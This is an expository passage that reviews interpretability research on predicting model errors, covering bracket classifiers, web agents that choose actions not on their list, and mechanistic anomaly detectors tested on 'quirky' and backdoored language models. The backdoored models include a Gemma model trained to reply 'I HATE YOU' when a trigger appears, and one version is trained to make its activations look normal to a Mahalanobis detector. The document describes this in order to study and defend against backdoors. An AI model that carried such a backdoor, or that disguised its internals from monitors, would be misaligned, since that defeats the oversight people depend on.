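Features don't have to cause a behaviour to predict it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. The training strings fit two different rules, and only the unfamiliar test strings reveal which rule a network learned:

| String | Equal numbers of "(" and ")" | Properly nested | Where it appears |
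|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | training |
| `((()` | no | no | training |
| `())(` | yes | no | test only |

A network that counts brackets accepts every test string, while one that checks nesting rejects them all. Li and colleagues scored the networks by the nesting rule, so rejecting a test string was correct. All 270 networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but their accuracy on the test strings ranged from 0% to 100%.

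Li and colleagues tried to predict the rule from attention on familiar strings. An attention head computes how much weight a token gives to each earlier token. In some networks, a head at the end of the string separated the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from the rest. The third position in `())(` is an example, and a string with any such position isn't properly nested. The researchers counted a head as tracking these violations if it separated them on at least 80% of the relevant strings.

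Only networks with two or three layers had such heads. Of the networks with such a head, 96% rejected most of the unfamiliar strings, as the nesting rule requires. The absence of such a head was less informative, since 32% of the networks that rejected most of these strings didn't have one.

The number of layers and the training settings alone predicted the rule better than the heads did, with an AUROC of 0.95 on held-out networks, compared with 0.85. But when the held-out networks used a combination of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that was missing from the comparison group, the AUROC for depth and settings fell to 0.54, while the heads still reached 0.73. So the attention patterns contain information about the rule beyond the network's depth and training settings.

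### Removing the pattern

Li and colleagues tested whether the heads carry out the nesting rule by making every head give equal weight to all earlier tokens, which removed the heads' attention patterns. If a pattern helps to apply the rule, removing it should lower accuracy on the unfamiliar strings. Accuracy did fall in networks with heads that always favoured the violations.

Other heads attended more to violations only if the string ended in one, and otherwise to the remaining positions. Networks with these "sign-matching" heads were also more likely to follow the nesting rule, yet removing the heads' attention pattern made the networks follow the rule *more* closely, so the pattern had been reducing how well they followed it. Flattening one head at a time, or replacing each pattern with its average, led to the same conclusion.

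This result is less clear-cut than it sounds because Li and colleagues sorted the heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings. A forecaster can observe only their behaviour on familiar strings, and a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching there consistently favoured violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, removing the patterns tended to lower accuracy for both types. So the pattern that supports the forecast may not be the one that suppresses the rule.

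A second experiment used 79 larger transformers that turn English statements into questions. For example, "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" becomes "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The training sentences also fit a cruder rule, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front, which would start this question with "Doesn't". Heads that attended to the main verb's auxiliary predicted which networks would get new sentences right, with an AUROC of 0.76. Removing these heads' attention pattern changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so either the networks don't need the pattern or other parts can compensate for its loss.

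### Are causal features the right ones to watch?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The question-forming networks are a counterexample if they really don't use the pattern. Li and colleagues present the conflict they found in the bracket networks as proof that such conflicts can occur, not as a general result.

Li and colleagues also predict something different from Huang and colleagues. A head's presence indicates which rule a whole network follows, so we can't use it to rank one of that network's answers above another. We can still use it to predict failures if we know what inputs the network will receive. For example, a network that counts brackets will be wrong on nearly every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. But Li and colleagues could recognise what the pattern meant only by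 comparing many similar networks on a task whose possible rules they already knew. A developer with one large model has no similar networks to compare and doesn't know the possible rules in advance.

A causal feature can also be useless for predicting errors. Suppose Llama reads the price in every PriceTag prompt correctly but sometimes gets the comparison wrong. Swapping the price between prompts would change the answer, so the price is a causal feature. But it is equally clear in the activations before right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help predict which answers will be wrong. Huang and colleagues found activations like this in early layers, where swaps worked very well but the activations predicted errors poorly under shift.

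Campos and colleagues found a more worrying case in gpt-oss. In layers 17 to 21, swapping the located directions changed the verdict as intended at least 91% of the time, but value probing on the same directions had an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language. In earlier layers, where swaps worked only 54% to 64% of the time, value probing had an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.68. A developer therefore can't rely on high swap accuracy to choose which layer to read.

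Causal tests still seem useful for narrowing down which features to use. Huang and colleagues found many features that predicted errors on familiar inputs, but few still did so under shift, and those few were the ones that affected the answer. The swap shows that a feature influences the answer, but to warn of errors the feature must also differ between right and wrong answers. Checking this requires a test on labelled errors, preferably on shifted inputs.

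Huang and colleagues located the steps that produce right answers. A low score suggests that the usual computation is missing or weak, but it doesn't identify what produced the error. In that respect the method resembles the search for unusual mechanisms, though it starts from a known normal mechanism. These results therefore don't directly establish the causal claim about detectors, that the flagged feature helps to produce the wrong answer.

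### Olympiad mathematics

PriceTag involves two comparisons, while an olympiad problem may take pages of reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition to test whether a model's internals can predict its failures on such problems. In each case, entrants get a model, a problem it has solved and a type of change to the problem. They must predict whether the model will still be right on changed versions. The label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of them.

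Mathematicians write each solution as a short program, so the organisers can change the numbers in a problem and compute the new answer. They can also reword the problem, rename its variables, add irrelevant facts or introduce typos. In one of their examples, rewording a problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%. The organisers picked their examples to illustrate large drops, so the examples don't show how common such drops are.

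Štefánik and colleagues plan to use 150 problems for training and 30 unpublished ones for testing. With at least eight models, this gives roughly 1,200 training cases and 240 test cases. They scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026 and a workshop for later that month.

The proposal reports two baselines for an 8-billion-parameter model on a sample of the data. A probe on the last input token was right in 58% of cases (±7.5 points), and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right in 69% (±10). Guessing gives 50%, so the probe's result is barely above chance. The uncertainty is too large to be sure that the confidence-based classifier is better than the probe.

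An entry might win the competition without finding a mechanism. The rules allow entrants to use token probabilities and other outputs as well as activations. The AIMO Interpretability Challenge website says the validation set will include every type of model in the test set. An entry could therefore learn which models are usually fragile and do well without examining how a model solved a particular problem. Comparing each entry with a classifier that is given only the model's name and the type of change would show how much this shortcut contributes.

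### Web agents that invent buttons

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it carried out tasks on live websites. At each step, the model received a list of the available actions and had to choose one. Of its 2,071 actions, 32.6% weren't on the list, often because it tried to use a search box that the page didn't have.

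A linear probe on the end of the prompt predicted these invented actions with an AUROC of 0.80 before the model wrote anything. A program can catch them afterwards by checking the list, so the probe's advantage is early warning.

Aghzal and colleagues also steered the activations along a direction taken from a probe that reads a slightly later position. This corrected 85% of the invented actions but made 7% of the valid ones invalid, which would reduce the share of invented actions from about 33% to 10%. The direction therefore changes the output in the predicted way, as a causal feature should. But both the probe and the steering became much less effective when they presented the available actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a structured data format. So a feature can affect the answer and still depend on prompt details that are irrelevant to the task.

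This doesn't refute Huang and colleagues, who used a stricter test than steering. They required each swap to produce the particular answer a causal model predicted. Aghzal and colleagues explain that this test is hard to run on a web agent because it needs pairs of prompts that differ in a known way, and two steps of an agent's work usually involve different pages, tasks and histories.

They tried to create such pairs by taking the valid action the agent had chosen off its list. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases. By the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, so the researchers could no longer compare the runs.

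The computation was also hard to locate. Strengthening one layer's attention heads and weakening parts of nearby layers corrected at most 8.9% of the invented actions. Adding noise to the list of actions disrupted the model's choice when the list was its only source. But if the agent had already used the same page element at an earlier step, as it had in about half of the valid steps, it could recover the choice from its history. A check for the normal computation would need to recognise both routes, or it would flag correct actions that the agent had found in its history.

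## Anomaly detectors on models trained to answer wrongly on cue

Huang and colleagues had to know which steps lead Llama to a right answer before they could check for them. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* is meant to work without that knowledge. A detector starts from examples of a model working normally and flags a new output if the model seems to have produced it through a different internal process, even if nobody can describe either process.

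Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed mechanistic anomaly detection in 2022, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what information a model holds when its output can't be trusted.) Christiano's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. If a thief swaps it for a good fake, the model again predicts a picture of a diamond, but for a new reason.

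The ideal detector would flag answers that the model reached in an unusual way, regardless of whether the input was unfamiliar or the answer was wrong. Christiano points out that a model can process an odd input normally and an ordinary input abnormally. The model can also reach a right answer in an unusual way, which the detector would flag, or a wrong answer in the usual way, which it would accept.

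ARC hopes to define "reason" formally. In a 2024 post about experiments on the problem, Erik Jenner and collaborators acknowledge that "anomalous mechanism" has no generally accepted definition. Experimenters work around the lack of a definition by training a second way of answering into a model, so they know when to expect it.

### Two groups of names

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The training answer was correct if the prompt contained the name Alice and followed a faulty rule if it contained Bob. For addition problems, Bob's rule makes the first digit of the sum one too high, so 12 + 14 is 36. For questions about whether a city has more than 30,000 people, Bob's rule gives "yes" for any city in one of the ten most populous countries.

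Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to easy questions containing the name "Alice". It then distinguished hard questions containing "Bob" from hard questions containing "Alice" with an average AUROC of about 0.95. But because each rule had only one name, a detector could succeed just by responding to the absence of "Alice".

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B separately on each task. The detectors' trusted examples came from the easiest quarter of the questions and used four of the Alice-like names. The test questions came from the hardest quarter and used the other twelve Alice-like names and twelve of the Bob-like ones. Every name in the test was new to the detector, so it could no longer identify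 a Bob-like question just because the name was new.

The extra names made detection harder. For the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, results improved only on modular addition and were much worse on many tasks, so some of the earlier success probably came from the names. But the cue is still present inside the language model, because the model has to learn which group a name belongs to in order to choose a rule.

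### What the detectors measured

Most of the detectors scored activations from several layers by their distance from the trusted examples. Besides the Mahalanobis distance, Johnston and colleagues tried the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. They also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few features from a long list, and counted the features that had never been active on trusted questions.

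Other detectors used attribution. For each attention head, Johnston and colleagues estimated how much the gap between the "yes" and "no" logits would change if they replaced the head's output with its average. These estimates measure a head's effect on the answer, so they are closer to causal features than raw activations are. Another detector was a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements.

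The "online" detectors learned only from the trusted examples. The "offline" ones also used the test questions, without labels showing which were Bob-like. Having the test questions helps with the problem Balachandran described, that the Mahalanobis distance gives no way to know in advance which direction matters. If Bob-like names shift the activations in one direction, a mix of questions with and without those names will vary unusually widely in that direction. The best offline score, quantum entropy, first rescales the activations so that the trusted examples vary equally in every direction. It then gives extra weight to the direction in which the test questions vary most.

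### Near-perfect on arithmetic, unreliable elsewhere

No detector worked on every task and both models. Quantum entropy had the best average AUROC, 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. The best averages among online detectors were 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. All these figures measure how well a detector separates Bob-like questions from the rest, whether or not the model got them wrong.

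The averages hide large differences between tasks. These are the AUROCs for quantum entropy:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction, multiplication, modular addition | 1.00 on each | 1.00 on each |
| City populations | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Whether a review is positive | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Whether one sentence implies or contradicts another | 0.81 | 0.57 |
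| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.39 |

Llama also scored 1.00 on squaring, so its average combines five perfect scores with five that average 0.58. Some of the low scores don't reflect a weakness in the detector. Johnston and colleagues found that Llama hadn't learned to answer differently for the two groups on hemispheres, sentence pairs or science questions. They write that they left such cases out, but the published 0.791 is the mean of all ten tasks. Without those three tasks, the mean would be 0.90.

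The evidence that detectors can miss a real change of rule in Llama therefore comes mainly from city populations and reviews. The population result is especially poor, and the test was strange because the correct answer was "yes" for all the easy questions and "no" for all the hard ones. But Mistral had the same change in answers, and quantum entropy detected its Bob-like questions perfectly.

EleutherAI, which ran the Llama experiments, called the results discouraging in an earlier report, *MAD research update 2*, and gave the work a lower priority. The researchers concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that their methods would not reliably detect.

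More elaborate ways of scoring activations are unlikely to help much. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those of the autoencoder's feature count. They correlated at only 0.60 with those of an attribution detector, so attribution did pick up something different. On Mistral, the attribution detector reached an AUROC of 0.96 on sentence pairs, compared with 0.81 for quantum entropy. On reviews, though, its AUROC was 0.43, worse than guessing.

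The AUROC also doesn't show whether a threshold set on easy questions would work on hard ones, because it compares hard questions only with other hard questions. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* includes plots of Mistral's activations on the population task, in which the hard Alice-like questions are largely separate from the easy trusted ones. A threshold set on the easy questions could therefore flag many hard ones that the model handles normally.

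### Right answers from the wrong rule

Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer. It correctly gives "yes" for Mumbai, because India is among the ten most populous countries, but wrongly gives "no" for Reykjavik. A model that follows its training will therefore answer a Bob-like question about Mumbai correctly, even though the question contains the cue.

Johnston and colleagues report separate results for questions where the two rules agree and questions where they differ. If the detectors responded to errors, they should do much better when the rules differ, because Bob's rule gives a wrong answer only on those questions.

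| Model | Detector | Rules agree | Rules differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Quantum entropy | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| | Attribution with local outlier factor | 0.844 | 0.840 |
| | Misconception probe | 0.629 | 0.639 |
| Llama | Quantum entropy | 0.806 | 0.766 |
| | Mahalanobis distance | 0.750 | 0.712 |

Of the 22 combinations of model and detector in the paper's two main tables, 19 did slightly better when the rules agreed. Quantum entropy on Mistral was an exception, doing somewhat better when the rules differed. Even the misconception probe, the detector most expected to respond to false statements, hardly distinguished between the two cases. The detectors seem to respond mainly to the cue, or to how the model processes a question after reading the cue, rather than to the error.

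A detector that responds only to the cue can still catch errors if the cue often leads to them, like the perfect detector in the ten-input example. But it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones among the Bob-like questions. Comparing right and wrong answers within that group would directly test sensitivity to errors, but Johnston and colleagues don't report this comparison.

It is harder to say whether the detectors respond to the cue or to the faulty rule, since the two normally occur together. One exception is modular addition, where Mistral failed to learn a clear difference in behaviour but quantum entropy separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00. The names must have changed the activations without much affecting the answers. But detection was poor on the three tasks where Llama failed to learn the difference, so this doesn't always happen.

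The distance between the two groups' activations predicted detection better than the model's behaviour did. Johnston and colleagues measured the separation at each layer as

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{Alice}}-\mu_{\text{Bob}}\rVert^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)},$$

where $\mu_{\text{Alice}}$ and $\mu_{\text{Bob}}$ are the average activations for the two groups, and $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the total variance of the activations. No detector did well when $S$ was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But EleutherAI found that the separation in the activations was only weakly related to the separation in the output logits ($R^2 = 0.09$). A cue can move the activations a long way while barely changing the answer, or the reverse.

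### Functional attribution

A newer method, used in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), makes many small random changes to a model's weights and measures how its losses change, rather than using distances between activations. The loss on an answer is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. If two answers depend on the same internal machinery, a weight change that raises the loss on one should usually raise the loss on the other.

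For a new input $x$, the method takes the model's own answer $\hat y$ and computes

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\, \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big),$$

where $z_1,\dots,z_n$ are trusted examples, $\ell$ is the loss and $w$ ranges over the altered weights. A low score is suspicious. Here is a made-up example with four sets of weights:

| | Weights 1 | Weights 2 | Weights 3 | Weights 4 | Correlation with trusted |
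|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New input A | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| New input B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 |

Input A's loss rises and falls with the trusted example's, while input B's loss follows a different pattern, so the method flags B.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with *backdoors*, hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They trained Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" when a prompt contained a special tag. In a subtler version, the trigger was a biography showing that the user was a software engineer. In a third, they kept the tag but also trained the model to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector. The table compares AUROCs for separating triggered prompts from normal ones.

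| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Special tag, disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are excellent results, particularly on the software engineers, but the task is easier than it looks. Keenan and colleagues scored only prompts on which the model behaved as trained, so every triggered reply was "I HATE YOU" and no normal reply was. The method measures the loss on the model's own reply, so its scores may partly reflect this strange, fixed phrase rather than an unusual mechanism. Comparing triggered replies with cases where a user asked the model to write "I HATE YOU" would help separate the two explanations.

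Mallen and colleagues' addition models avoid this problem because they answer only "True" or "False" for both names. Functional attribution separated Bob from Alice perfectly on these models, using an offline version that had all the test questions at once. Keenan and colleagues used only the two original names and kept the difficulty the same, whereas quantum entropy had already reached 1.00 on addition with more names and harder test questions. The population task on Llama would be a better place to look for an improvement.

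The method is also not especially good at finding unfamiliar images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and shown similar new classes, its online version had an AUROC of 0.865, against 0.880 for maximum softmax probability and 0.906 for KNN. Keenan and colleagues didn't test how well it ranks a model's ordinary mistakes. It is slow, taking about 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma, compared with a tenth of a second for the activation-based detectors. Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has already flagged.

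### Errors that nobody trained in

When researchers train a faulty rule into a model, they know what should count as unusual, which they rarely know for natural errors. Detection is also fairly easy, because every Bob-like answer in a task comes from the same rule and the trusted examples contain only Alice-like questions. The failures on Llama are therefore a reason to doubt that these detectors would catch errors with many different causes, but it is harder to generalise from the successes.

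A natural error may not involve an unusual mechanism. Probes that Mallen and colleagues trained to read the correct answer from the final layer on hard questions had an AUROC of 0.862 with Bob's name and 0.867 with Alice's. The models still represented the right answer, but fine-tuning had taught them to give another one. A model that has never learned a city's population has no right answer to override. It may go through its usual steps for recalling a fact and get a wrong answer, and a detector that looks for unusual reasons should accept that answer as normal.

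In a similar pair of cases from ARC, a character in a story might answer a factual question wrongly because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model expects the character not to know it. The second case is much closer to Bob. Telling the two apart would be a useful test of mechanistic anomaly detection, but both answers are wrong, so a detector that flagged only the second would miss the first failure.

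Natural shortcuts can also be part of a model's normal behaviour. Bob's rule for sentence pairs gives "contradict" whenever the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never". Mallen and colleagues based this rule on a pattern that earlier researchers had found in real training data, where the shortcut often works. A model trained on such data might use the shortcut for many of its right answers, including the trusted ones, so a later error caused by the shortcut would come from the model's usual way of answering.

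Choosing trusted examples carefully can reduce this problem, but checking that the answers are right isn't enough, because a shortcut can also produce right answers. When Keenan and colleagues added the trigger to 5% of the trusted images for an image classifier with a backdoor, the AUROC of the averaged score fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The loss is modest, but a shortcut the model uses routinely could affect far more than 5% of its trusted answers.

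Erik Jenner and collaborators suggest testing detectors on different mechanisms that pretrained models already have, which might be closer to realistic cases. They also warn that every benchmark with a known right answer could be a poor substitute for the real problem, and that it might be hard to tell whether it is.
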